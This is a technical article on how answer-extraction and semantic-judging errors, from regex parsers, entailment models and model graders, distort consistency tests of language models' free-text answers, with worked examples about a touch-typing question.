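# How answer-extraction and semantic-judging errors affect tests of free-text consistency in language models

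## Free-text consistency tests and the labelling step

People word the same question in different ways, and a large language model whose answer depends on the wording is hard to rely on, even if one of its answers is right. A consistency test measures this dependence by comparing the model's answers to two or more phrasings of the same question.

Such tests have found considerable apparent inconsistency. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on reworded factual and mathematical questions. Overall accuracy usually changed by five percentage points or less, but for some models the result on the original wording differed from the majority result across all wordings on up to 23% of questions. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reworded one sentence in each of 919 medical exam questions. This changed the model's answer 14.1%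 of the time, almost as often as swapping the patient's gender did (14.9%).

The medical questions were multiple-choice, and *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes the check for sameness as trivial in that setting, since each answer is a single letter. Free-text answers are harder to compare because a person or, more often, a program has to decide whether "Certainly" and "I'd say so" are the same answer. Every figure the test produces depends on those decisions.

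### The steps of a test

A consistency test first has to check that its rewordings keep the same meaning, because different questions can have different correct answers. Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, warn against relying on embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) for this check, because "has chest pain" and "denies chest pain" can have similar embeddings. They instead keep a rewording only if an entailment model, a classifier trained to detect logical implication, classifies each version as implying the other. A language model and a clinical expert then check the rewordings further. Faghih and colleagues also combine a language model with two-way entailment. Their human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs of questions and agreed with the automatic check on 92 to 98% of them, depending on the dataset, so a few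 pairs with different meanings probably remained. On one set of maths problems, a stricter filter raised agreement from 92.4% to about 97.7% without changing the broad pattern of results, so bad paraphrases don't seem to be the main explanation there.

Next, the researcher collects answers. One design collects many answers to each phrasing of a single question. Another collects one answer per phrasing across hundreds of questions and reports a flip rate, the fraction of questions for which the answer changes with the phrasing.

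The next step is labelling, in which a tool called a *labeller* turns answers into labels. The labeller may be a parser, which extracts an answer using fixed rules; an entailment model; or a model grader, which is a second language model instructed to classify what the first one wrote. Some labellers put each answer into a category such as "yes". An *equivalence judge* compares two answers and outputs whether they mean the same thing.

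The researcher then compares the phrasings and tests whether chance could explain the difference. If the answers are labelled by category, the researcher can subtract the share of "yes" labels under one phrasing from the share under the other. If they are judged in pairs, the researcher can test whether answers to different phrasings resemble each other less than answers to the same phrasing do. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) takes the second approach, but uses a numerical similarity score instead of a same-or-different verdict.

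Either comparison can yield a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the phrasing had no effect. Rauba and colleagues calculate it by permutation. They pool the answers to both phrasings, split them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recompute the difference. They repeat this many times, and if *c* of the *B* random splits produce a difference at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (*c* + 1)/(*B* + 1). For plain yes/no counts, Fisher's exact test uses the same logic but calculates the p-value with a formula instead of reshuffling.

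### Why some difference is expected by chance

A language model computes a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and then usually draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how far the draw can stray from the most probable choice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* notes that commercial services still return varying answers at temperature 0, where the model should always take the most probable option. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that exact repeats of a prompt at temperature 0 gave distinct outputs in about 24% of runs for one small OpenAI model and 9% for one small Llama model. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

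Two batches of answers to the same phrasing will rarely match exactly. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of answering "yes" each time. Ten answers will contain seven yeses on average, but exactly seven only about 27% of the time, and two separate batches of ten will contain the same number of yeses only about one time in five. Getting eight yeses from ten answers to one wording and six from ten answers to another would therefore reveal very little about the effect of the wording. One answer per prompt is even less informative, because the effect of the prompt is then statistically indistinguishable from random variation between answers, according to *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026).

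Faghih and colleagues deal with this by using deterministic decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next token. That removes most of the noise, though the temperature-0 results above suggest that some may remain. In one of their analyses, Yang and colleagues sample repeatedly from the same prompt to measure how much the output varies without any rewording.

Large samples can rule out chance as the explanation for a difference in answers, but they leave open whether the difference matters. Acharyya, Priebe and Helm (2025), in *Testing for LLM response differences*, asked a Llama model whether the statistician R. A. Fisher was great, using two wordings that differed in little more than the dots after his initials. With 168,700 answers to each, the estimated shares of "yes" were 0.870 and 0.948, and Fisher's exact test gave a p-value of about zero. Acharyya and colleagues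 consider it unwanted to reject the hypothesis of equal shares here, since no ordinary user would care about the dots. They propose testing whether a new wording's share falls outside the range found across a family of equivalent wordings. Someone testing for consistency would probably disagree, because such a test is meant to detect gaps like this one, of almost eight percentage points between equivalent wordings.

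In their main experiment, they instructed the model to answer only "yes" or "no", which leaves very little to label. This is a sensible way to avoid the labelling problem when it suits the research question, but it no longer tests free text, and a model limited to one word may behave differently than when it can explain itself.

### Strings, meanings and labels

The answers to two phrasings of a question can differ in their string, meaning category or label. The *string* is the answer's exact sequence of characters. The *meaning category* is the answer's true category, as a careful human reader would assign it. The *label* is the category that an automatic tool assigns.

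Strings often differ without differing in meaning. Rauba and colleagues give the example of "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy", which make the same recommendation. The drift figures quoted above also compare strings, so they don't measure how often the meaning of the model's answers changed.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) did much to shift consistency tests from comparing strings to comparing meanings, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. They wanted to detect when a model is making things up by sampling several answers to a question and measuring how widely the answers vary. Comparing strings would count "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three different answers, so they first group answers that imply each other and then measure the variation across groups.

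Farquhar and colleagues also report a case where the grouping went wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and sometimes only the year. The method put these answers in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. Farquhar and colleagues note that the distinction was probably irrelevant in that context, though it might matter to a historian reconstructing that week. Meaning categories therefore depend on what the researcher wants to know, and they have to be defined before anyone can call a label wrong. Faghih and colleagues face the same choice with their maths problems, which they score in two ways. A model that gives two wrong answers, 12 to one phrasing and 15 to another, is consistent if the categories are "correct" and "incorrect", but inconsistent if each number is its own category.

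The researcher's question is about meanings, but only labels enter the calculation. Rauba and colleagues are candid about this limit in their own method: it can detect only differences that show up in the similarity score, so a null result means no detectable shift under that score. Trouble can also run the other way, with a labeller splitting answers that belong together, as when a rigid matching rule gives different scores to equivalent answers in an example from Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*

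The following example, whose verdicts are invented but plausible, shows how much labellers can disagree. The question is "Is it worth learning to touch-type as an adult?", and the categories are "yes" (the answer recommends learning, perhaps with an ordinary condition attached) and "not yes" (everything else, including refusals). The parser labels each answer by the first "yes" or "no" in the text and assigns "not yes" if it finds neither. The equivalence judge checks whether the answer and the sentence "Yes, it is worth it" imply each other. The grader is instructed to decide whether the answer amounts to a yes.

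| Answer | Careful reader | Parser | Equivalence judge | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it is." | yes | yes | same | yes |
| "Absolutely, it pays for itself within months." | yes | not yes | different | yes |
| "No question about it: learn." | yes | not yes | same | yes |
| "Yes, if you type for several hours a day." | yes | yes | different | not yes |
| "Some say yes, but most adults gain too little to bother." | not yes | yes | different | not yes |

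The parser misreads "No question" and the "yes" that the last answer attributes to other people. The equivalence judge mishandles extra detail, because "it is worth it" does not imply "within months". The grader treats the condition about several hours a day as a hedge. The careful reader counts four yeses out of five. The parser and the grader each count three, but they label four of the five answers differently, so anyone comparing only their totals would wrongly conclude that they agree.

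For factual questions, Faghih and colleagues use four model graders and accept a label only when at least three agree, including the two they designate as stronger. They also keep the grading instructions and criteria the same across paraphrases, so that differences in labels will reflect the tested model's behaviour. Holding the grader fixed is clearly better than letting it vary, but it may still make different mistakes on the two sets of answers. If one phrasing produces more conditional answers than another, a grader that tends to mislabel conditional answers will make more errors on that phrasing.

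### How to describe a labeller's errors

The vocabulary comes from medicine, where a diagnostic test plays the part of the labeller. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, defines a test's error rates by comparison with a gold standard, a procedure that by definition makes no mistakes. Here the gold standard is the careful human reader. *Sensitivity* is the probability that an answer in a category receives that category's label, and *specificity* is the probability that an answer outside the category does not. For the category "yes", the possibilities fit in a two-by-two table:

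| | Labelled "yes" | Labelled "not yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Means "yes" | sensitivity | 1 − sensitivity |
| Does not mean "yes" | 1 − specificity | specificity |

This is a *confusion matrix*: the probabilities of each label given each meaning category. Every row adds up to one. With more categories the table grows, and the cells away from the diagonal then show which categories the labeller mixes up. (Some authors swap the rows and columns, and many fill the cells with counts.)

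*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.4 as an equivalence judge on 164 pairs drawn from work on reviews of scientific papers. The model recognised 61 of the 70 pairs that were truly similar, a sensitivity of 0.871. The other nine were *false splits*, in which it judged one meaning to be two. It also got 91 of the 94 pairs that were not similar right, a specificity of 0.968. The other three were *false merges*, in which it judged two meanings to be one.

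*Youden's J* puts the two rates into a single number:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For GPT-5.4 on those pairs, J is about 0.84. J is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the meanings, whether it guesses at random or always answers "yes" (sensitivity 1, specificity 0). A negative J means that the labels tend to be reversed, so swapping them would make J positive.

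Accuracy, the share of labels that are right, is more familiar but can mislead. If nine answers in ten mean "yes", labelling every answer "yes" is 90% accurate. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two model judges that look for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contain one. The first judge has a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92, and the second has rates of 0.76 and 0.85. The first has the higher accuracy, 0.90 against 0.85, because most responses are harmless and it seldom raises a false alarm. The second has the higher J, 0.61 against 0.49. Collot and colleagues recommend choosing judges by J or by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which always ranks them in the same order. This seems right for comparing two groups of answers, since J does not change merely because one category becomes more common.

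A labeller's error rates depend on the answers being labelled as well as on the labeller. The same is true of diagnostic tests. Habibzadeh notes that sensitivity and specificity, in theory fixed properties of a test, shift in practice with the people studied, and cites a review of 416 diagnostic studies in which specificity tended to be lower where the disease was more common. A labeller has *equal error rates* when its confusion matrix is the same for every phrasing, which statisticians call non-differential misclassification. It has *unequal error rates* when the matrix differs between phrasings, which they call differential misclassification.

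### The running example

The calculations from here on use the touch-typing question. Phrasing A is "Is it worth learning to touch-type as an adult?" Phrasing B is "As an adult, is learning to touch-type worth it?" A researcher collects 400 free-text answers to each from the same model, at a temperature above zero. A labeller marks every answer "yes" or "not yes". The researcher then compares the shares of "yes" labels under A and B and computes a p-value.

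The model's true long-run share of answers that mean "yes" is 0.70 under both phrasings, so each batch of 400 contains 280 such answers on average. The model is therefore consistent by construction, but the researcher has only the 800 labels to judge this from.

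## Parsers and string matching

A parser needs the least compute of any labeller and is the easiest to inspect. Its rules are usually regular expressions ("regexes"), search patterns such as "the words *the answer is*, then a single capital letter". It always gives the same text the same label. But it also tends to make the same mistake on answers written in the same style, and rephrasing a question can change the style of a model's answers without changing their meaning.

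### From text to label

Parsers usually normalise the text first by converting it to lower case, stripping bold type and other formatting, and removing any reasoning that precedes the answer.

Next, parsers search for a pattern, ideally one that the prompt asked for. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, told models to finish with "Final answer:" and captured the text after it. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) looks first for a boxed value, because models often put calculated results in a box. Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, read a sample of multiple-choice answers, wrote 18 patterns to fit them, tried the patterns in order and kept the first match.

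If the pattern is missing, the parser falls back to a looser rule, such as searching for a keyword anywhere in the text or taking the last number. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether models know how widely a cultural norm applies, reads the word after "Label:" and otherwise searches the whole response for keywords. Looser rules leave fewer answers unlabelled but produce more wrong labels. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels* (2026) accepts the first whole number from 1 to 100 in a reply, so "On a scale from 1 to 100, I'd give it 85" would score 1. The loosest pattern of Molfese and colleagues needs only the word "is" and a capital letter, so it would extract A from "The most tempting option is A. The evidence favours C."

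The last step compares the extracted text with a list of options or a reference answer. Exact match requires identical strings, so it works for little beyond single letters. Word-overlap scores also count partial matches. ROUGE-L, for example, finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, gaps allowed, and divides twice its length by the total number of words in both. This is a poor measure of meaning in short answers. "Yes, it is worth it" scores 8/11, or 0.73, against "No, it is not worth it" because they share four words in order, but it scores 0 against "Absolutely". For mathematics, tools such as Math-Verify convert both answers into expressions and check whether they are equal, so 1/2 matches 0.5. Formatting can still make the check fail. In an example from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, a model correctly ended with 45 but wrapped the number in a box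 and LaTeX brackets, and the check failed to match it to the reference answer, 45.

### Answers that parsers misread

The table below shows what a reasonable-looking parser extracts from invented answers to the touch-typing question. The parser takes the first "yes" or "no" after "Final answer:". If there is none, it takes the last "yes" or "no" in the text. If the text contains neither word, it reports the answer as unparsed.

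| Answer | Problem | Careful reader | Parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Well worth it. I can't see why anyone would say no." | option named only to be rejected | yes | not yes |
| "Final answer: no. Wait, I forgot the time it saves. Final answer: yes." | corrected answer | yes | not yes |
| "No for most people, yes for a few." | hedge | not yes | yes |
| "Absolutely." | synonym | yes | unparsed |
| "Anyone who types daily recovers the hours within a year, so I would learn." | missing final line | yes | unparsed |
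| "One could say no, as the first weeks are slow. But the long-term gain" | truncation | unfinished | not yes |

Each of these errors has an obvious fix, but most of the fixes cause new errors. Taking the last "Final answer" instead of the first would handle a model that corrects itself, but it would misread one that gives its verdict and then illustrates the format. Adding "absolutely" to the list of words that count as yes would catch that synonym, but it would also count "absolutely not" as a yes. Only truncation can be fixed without this problem, by letting the model write more.

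### Measured error rates

In the earlier *xFinder* paper, Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced these rules with small language models trained only to extract answers. Each model receives the question, the response, the expected type of answer and the permitted options, and outputs an option or "no valid answer". They trained 19 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on 26,900 labelled responses. On 4,482 hand-labelled responses from tasks outside the training set, the smallest model extracted the right answer 93.4% of the time and an 8-billion-parameter model 95.2%. The best regex module from three popular evaluation toolkits reached 74.4% on the lettered and mathematical questions, the only types it could handle.

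The same regex module did much better, at 88.7%, when judging whether a response was right or wrong. If the model's answer is wrong, a failed extraction is usually marked wrong too, so the verdict is correct by luck. A consistency test that compares the answers themselves doesn't benefit from this luck, so published grading accuracy probably overstates how well a parser would perform in such a test.

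Molfese and colleagues measured how the errors depend on the prompt, which is more relevant to consistency tests. They put 50 exam questions to five models under four kinds of prompt and had four people extract the intended answer from all 1,000 responses. The table shows agreement with these human labels as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect. "First-token probability" ignores the response text and takes the option letter with the highest probability of being the model's next word. The last column shows agreement among the annotators.

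| Prompt | Regex | First-token probability | xFinder (8 billion) | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format instruction | 90.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason first, then "Answer: X" | 84.3 | n/a | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Answer exactly as "Answer: X" | 97.9 | 94.1 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Five worked examples | 97.3 | 90.4 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

People could usually find the intended answer, whichever prompt was used. The regexes and the trained extractor both did worst when the model reasoned first, even though that prompt also asked for a fixed final line. If one of two phrasings merely encourages a model to explain itself, their extraction error rates could therefore differ. Yu and colleagues likewise attribute a fall in regex accuracy on their second test set to prompts without a format restriction, though the tasks also changed.

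Trained extractors can also return an answer that the model did not clearly give. Molfese and colleagues used another model to rewrite responses so that the final answer contradicted the reasoning, as when a model argues that most Venus figurines come from Europe and concludes "Africa". Their annotators treat such a response as having no valid answer. xFinder did so for only 1.3% of these responses, and for 3.3% of responses that argued for several options at once. It picked an option for the rest. Molfese and colleagues also found that, under adversarial prompts, trained extractors may answer the question from their own knowledge when they have no access to the model's answer. This would seriously distort a consistency test, because the extractor would supply the same correct answer for every phrasing and make an inconsistent model look consistent.

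The most extensive figures come from Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, who ran 36 models on 15 benchmarks. A large language model produced their reference labels, and it agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of 3,212 checked judgments. The table shows, for five of the models, the percentage of responses in which their regex found no answer.

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | GPQA (graduate science) | SQuAD-v2 (reading) | GSM8K (school maths) | MATH (competition maths) |
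|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 3.6 | 36.4 | 33.9 | 28.1 | 84.9 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 25.4 | 92.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.0 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0.0 | 51.1 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 15.8 |

A parser can work perfectly for a model on one benchmark and fail on most of the same model's answers on another. For Llama-3 70B, extraction never failed on easy science questions but failed on nine in ten competition problems, which cut the model's measured accuracy there by 71.5 percentage points. Extraction mostly fails less often for larger models, so this result is a large exception. Harder questions produce more failures, some of them probably because generation stopped at 2,048 tokens and cut off the response.

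A low rate of parsing failures is also weak evidence that the scores are accurate. The regex found an answer in nearly every Gemma-3 27B response on the reading tasks, but the model still lost 28.7 points of accuracy because the extracted text did not match the reference closely enough. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues also trained a small classifier to judge correctness from the question, the response and the reference answer. On reading tasks, it agreed with the reference labels 89.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for the regex. When they used the classifier only on responses the regex could not parse, agreement rose to just 75.2%. Most of the errors were in answers that had apparently parsed successfully, so a researcher who inspects only the parsing failures would miss them.

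These results come from particular patterns and models, many of the models small, and a carefully tuned parser can do better. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* checked 500 responses by hand and reports that its parser extracted an answer from 98.7%, with 0.9% false positives. In *ScopeBench*, every response from 17 of the 21 models could be parsed on all four tasks. However, both used tasks with short, well-defined answers, which are easier to extract than answers in free text.

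### The price of a fixed format

Telling the model exactly how to answer avoids most of these problems, but it lowered accuracy in Molfese and colleagues' data. With xFinder as the extractor, models scored 2.3 points higher without the format instruction, and about 5 points higher on science and mathematics questions. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a much larger drop when the instruction left no room for reasoning. On GSM8K, models averaged 43.1% when they could write only the final line, compared with 73.6% when they could reason first. The milder instruction, to answer freely and then add a final line, also lowered accuracy on some tasks. On the conversational reading benchmark CoQA, average accuracy was 76.5% with the final line and 86.7% with no format instruction.

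To test whether a model's reasoning reaches the same answer from two phrasings of a question, the best compromise seems to be asking the model to reason freely and then state its answer on a final line, with the same instruction in both prompts. Ordinary users don't ask for a final line, so a researcher studying how the model treats them has to accept responses that are harder to label.

### Answers that cannot be parsed

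When a parser finds no label in an answer, the researcher has to decide how to count that answer. Suppose that phrasing B of the touch-typing question draws more answers like "Absolutely" than phrasing A does, and the parser finds no label in 20% of the "yes" answers to B. It reads all other answers to both phrasings correctly. Of the 400 answers to B, 280 mean "yes" and 120 mean "not yes". The parser reads 224 of the 280 and all of the 120, leaving 56 without a label. The measured share of "yes" answers to A is still correct, at 0.70.

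| Treatment of the 56 answers | Share of "yes" under B | Apparent gap from A |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 224/344 = 0.65 | 0.05 |
| Count them as "not yes" | 224/400 = 0.56 | 0.14 |
| Ask again until the parser succeeds | about 0.65 | about 0.05 |
| Keep them as a category | 0.56, with 0.14 unparsed | between 0 and 0.14 |

Studies usually drop failures, which is harmless when they are rare. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) excludes its failures, which stay below 1% for every model and game. If 1% of answers are missing under each phrasing, the worst case is that all the missing answers to one phrasing mean "yes" and all those to the other mean "not yes". Two true shares of 0.70 would then come out as 0.697 and 0.707. At higher rates it matters whether failures are spread evenly, which an overall rate doesn't show. *Examining Social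 Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) drops 1.51% of its outputs but reports the valid share separately for each model, task and prompting strategy, so readers can see where failures are concentrated. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, recommend checking invalid-output rates, among other checks, before relying on simulated survey respondents.

Parsing failures caused by the model should be kept in a consistency test. A model that contradicts itself under one phrasing and not under the other is inconsistent, and dropping those answers removes the evidence. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* defends excluding its parsing failures on the grounds that they are faults of the model and not of the parser. It attributes them to contradictory answers (47%), extreme verbosity (31%) and endless repetition (22%), though if this breakdown covers only the 500 responses checked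 by hand, it rests on six or seven cases.

Counting unparseable responses as wrong makes sense if following the format is part of the task. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), which studies whether models abstain when no listed option is correct, does this for ordinary accuracy. It excludes these responses from its abstention rates and tracks them separately, on the grounds that they reflect format-following or the evaluation pipeline rather than the choice of an answer. The same distinction applies to the touch-typing test, where counting "Absolutely" as "not yes" produces a 14-point gap that would almost never arise by chance, even though the model is fully consistent.

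Asking the same question again and applying the same parser doesn't remove the bias. Each new answer to B has a 56% chance of being a readable "yes" and a 30% chance of being a readable "not yes", so 0.56/0.86, or 65%, of the answers that eventually parse are yeses, the same share as if the researcher had dropped the failures. Retrying may also recover nothing. When *ScopeBench* queried its models again, every new response was unparseable too. Rereading the stored answers with better patterns, which *ScopeBench* tried first, requires no new queries and addresses the cause of the failures.

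How a study handles answers that are still missing after retries also matters. *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, which has models revise their estimates over many turns, carries the previous estimate forward. Its main classifications survived a check on this rule, but in a consistency test the rule would make missing answers look perfectly stable. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, asked models to play 100 characters and rate moral statements from 0 to 5. They repeated failed attempts, then accepted ratings that came later in the text, and finally dropped any character with a rating still missing. Four of the 15 models had no failures, while Gemini 2.5 Flash had 1,924. Two characters caused problems in several models, with no obvious reason in their descriptions. *A Comprehensive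 Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2025) likewise found that the rate of invalid responses changed with the version of the prompt. Since failures depend on the prompt, it is risky to assume that they are equally common for two phrasings.

Keeping unparsed answers as a category loses the least information, if the researcher reports it. *ScopeBench* labels them "unknown" and keeps them in the denominator of every rate but doesn't count them as errors, which slightly lowers all its error rates. In the running example, the 56 unparsed answers could all mean "yes" or all mean "not yes", so B's true share is between 0.56 and 0.70. That range includes A's share, so the researcher can't claim an inconsistency without reading the 56 answers. Reading them would take a few minutes and show whether the two shares differ.

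Refusals need separate handling because a parser returns the same blank for "I can't advise on that" as for "Absolutely". A refusal is a meaningful answer, and in the running example it counts as "not yes" by definition. For example, a model might give 70 yeses and 30 noes to one phrasing of a question, and 56 yeses, 24 noes and 20 refusals to another. Dropping the refusals makes the share of "yes" 0.70 under both phrasings, which hides a real effect of the wording. A researcher should therefore sort the blanks into refusals, truncated answers, failed requests and answers in an unexpected format before deciding how to treat each group.

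## Entailment models and model graders

Entailment models and model graders have learned from large amounts of text to recognize different wordings of the same thing, so they don't depend on lists of words or patterns. Their mistakes are harder to predict than a parser's because researchers have no written rules to inspect.

### The two-way entailment test

One text entails another if the second follows from the first. "It takes a month to learn and is worth it" entails "It is worth it". The shorter answer doesn't entail the longer one, because it doesn't include how long learning takes. An entailment model takes two texts in a fixed order and estimates the probabilities of three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral, which means neither.

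Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar built an equivalence judge on this idea in 2023, when they introduced semantic entropy, the measure of variation in meaning that Farquhar and colleagues later used to detect made-up answers. The judge treats two answers as having the same meaning if each entails the other, as *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) describes. Kuhn and colleagues ran this test with a version of DeBERTa, a fairly small language model, trained on labelled sentence pairs. Farquhar and colleagues instead gave GPT-3.5 the question and both answers and asked it for one of the three labels.

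Checking entailment in both directions separates general answers from specific ones. If the question is where a train is going, "Lyon" and "Marseille" both entail "France", so a one-way test could put all three answers in the same group, even though the two cities are different destinations.

The test requires a lot of computation for large samples. The 800 answers in the running example form 319,600 pairs, and each pair needs two checks. A researcher who knows the categories in advance can instead compare every answer with one fixed sentence, such as "Yes, it is worth it", which takes only 1,600 checks.

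### Why added detail causes false splits

If one person says "Charles Darwin" wrote *On the Origin of Species* and another says "Charles Darwin, who published it in 1859", they agree with each other. The longer answer entails the shorter one, but a strict two-way test counts them as different answers because the shorter one doesn't entail the date.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured how badly this affects an entailment model. They sampled 20 answers to each of many factual questions, then paired each question's shortest and longest correct answers. Across 1,000 such pairs, the probability of entailment, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291.

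Extra detail can't fully explain the low average, because it should block entailment only from the short answer to the long one. If the long answer had nearly always entailed the short one, the average would have been about 0.5 or higher. Another likely cause is that the short answers are often bare names, while entailment models are trained on complete sentences. When Hoche and colleagues compared a full-sentence answer with the bare name or phrase in the dataset's answer key, the score was lower still, at 0.265.

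These pairs are close to a worst case because Hoche and colleagues deliberately chose the extremes of length. A language model also decided which answers were correct, so some pairs may actually differ in meaning. But differences in length are common in consistency tests, where one phrasing of a prompt may well lead to longer answers than another.

Two easy changes can reduce the problem. One is to make the answers more alike. McCabe and colleagues, like several earlier studies, told the tested model to answer in a single brief but complete sentence. This has the same drawback as any other format instruction. The other is to change the instructions to the judge. *VISTA* (Liao, Deng and Ren, 2026), a study of unusual behaviour in models that interpret images, used a language model as the entailment judge and told it to ignore differences in detail and check only whether one response's core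 claim covers the other's. That should help with Darwin's publication date. But the judge now has to identify the core claim, and in "Yes, if you type for several hours a day" the condition could be a detail or part of that claim.

### Why near meanings merge

False merges happen when two answers differ only in the part that matters. The clearest measurements are for embeddings, which some researchers use to judge equivalence with less compute. They treat two answers as the same if their embeddings are close enough. Hoche and colleagues took 1,000 correct answers and had a language model change only the key fact in each, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. A general-purpose text encoder gave the original and altered answers an average similarity of 0.91 on a scale where 1 is identical. The two versions share their topic and nearly all their words, and a general encoder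 gives little weight to the one detail that differs.

Entailment models do better, but they also merge answers that differ in meaning. In *Anchor and Check*, Chejarla (2026) used a small DeBERTa model to compare pairs of short answers to trivia and search questions. The model merged 9,812 pairs. One person inspected a random 200 of these and found 175 acceptable, such as "yale" with "yale university", 9 debatable and 16 clearly wrong. Ten of the wrong merges joined distinct short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", which are different fruits.

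The 8% figure is the share of merged pairs that clearly should have stayed apart. It differs from the judge's false merge rate (one minus specificity), which is the share of pairs with different meanings that the judge merges. Chejarla's model compared 297,463 pairs and merged 9,812. If 8% of those merges were wrong, there were about 785 false merges, and if most of the remaining pairs really did differ, the judge merged only about 0.3% of the pairs with different meanings. A researcher deciding whether to trust a particular merge needs the share of merges that are wrong, while one correcting an agreement rate needs the false merge rate. With only 200 pairs inspected, the true share of wrong merges could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 13%.

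For answers this short, an entailment model can do worse than string matching. Chejarla also compared the answers by exact match, ignoring capitalization, punctuation and articles. Replacing exact match with entailment made every agreement-based method 1.1 to 2.6 points worse at detecting the tested models' errors, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Chejarla suspects that a larger entailment model would avoid most of the wrong merges, but didn't test one because it would have been too slow.

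Tuning a judge involves trading one error against the other. Hoche and colleagues trained their own encoder on groups of three answers to the same question, two correct and one incorrect, to place correct answers close together and incorrect ones further away. This lowered the similarity of the altered Darwin-style pairs from 0.91 to 0.45, while the short and long correct answers scored 0.80. The encoder still needs a cut-off above which two answers count as the same. Raising the cut-off merges fewer answers and splits more, and moving it from 0.3 to 0.7 raised the accuracy of one error-detection method from 66 to 75 on the same scale. The best cut-off for detecting errors may not be the best one for a consistency test, so borrowing it from another study is risky.

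### From pairs to clusters

If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. An equivalence judge's verdicts don't necessarily have this property, called transitivity. Chejarla gives an example with dates, using a rule that treats a missing month or day as compatible with anything. Under this rule, "2000" matches both 1 January 2000 and 2 February 2000, but those two dates don't match each other.

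This matters as soon as a researcher sorts answers into clusters. The usual method is greedy. It takes the answers one at a time, and each answer joins the first existing cluster whose representative it matches or, if there is none, starts a new cluster. In the version that follows, the representative is the cluster's first member. Suppose the answers to the touch-typing question include these three:

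- P: "Yes."
- Q: "Yes, if you type a lot."
- R: "Only if you type for hours every day."

Suppose also that a judge matches P with Q and Q with R, but not P with R. The clusters then depend on the procedure:

| Procedure | Clusters |
|---|---|
| Greedy, in the order P, Q, R | P and Q together, R alone |
| Greedy, in the order Q, P, R | all three together |
| Greedy, in the order R, Q, P | R and Q together, P alone |
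| Connected components (any chain of matches links answers) | all three together |
| Every pair in a cluster must match | P and Q, or Q and R, but never all three |

If a consistency test processes all the answers to phrasing A before those to phrasing B, most representatives will come from A, and the judge will compare answers to B with answers to A far more often than the other way round. Shuffling the two sets together before clustering avoids this asymmetry, and repeating the analysis with several shuffles shows how much the order affects the results. A test that uses the pairwise verdicts directly avoids the problem because it has no clusters.

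Liao and colleagues tested whether the linking rule changed their conclusions. Their main analysis used connected components and flagged 142 cases in which a model's responses were unusually uniform and differed from those of other models. A stricter rule based on mutual entailment flagged 138, and 18 of the 20 most suspicious cases stayed in the top 20. Changing the entailment judge changed the number of flagged cases by fewer than ten. These small changes are reassuring for a search for extreme cases, which borderline matches rarely affect, but they are weaker evidence about consistency tests, where borderline matches count as much as the others.

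McCabe and colleagues compared each method's complete clusterings of answers with a person's. They collected 100 answers from GPT-4o-mini to each of 131 questions that have several correct answers, such as "Name a continent on Earth". One person then sorted the answers by meaning. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each method agreed with that person about whether the two answers belonged together. For embeddings, it gives the best result in each column among several settings.

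| Method | Questions with several meanings among the answers | Questions with a single meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way entailment, GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 80% |
| Two-way entailment, DeBERTa | 85% | 89% |
| Embeddings | 82% | 80% |

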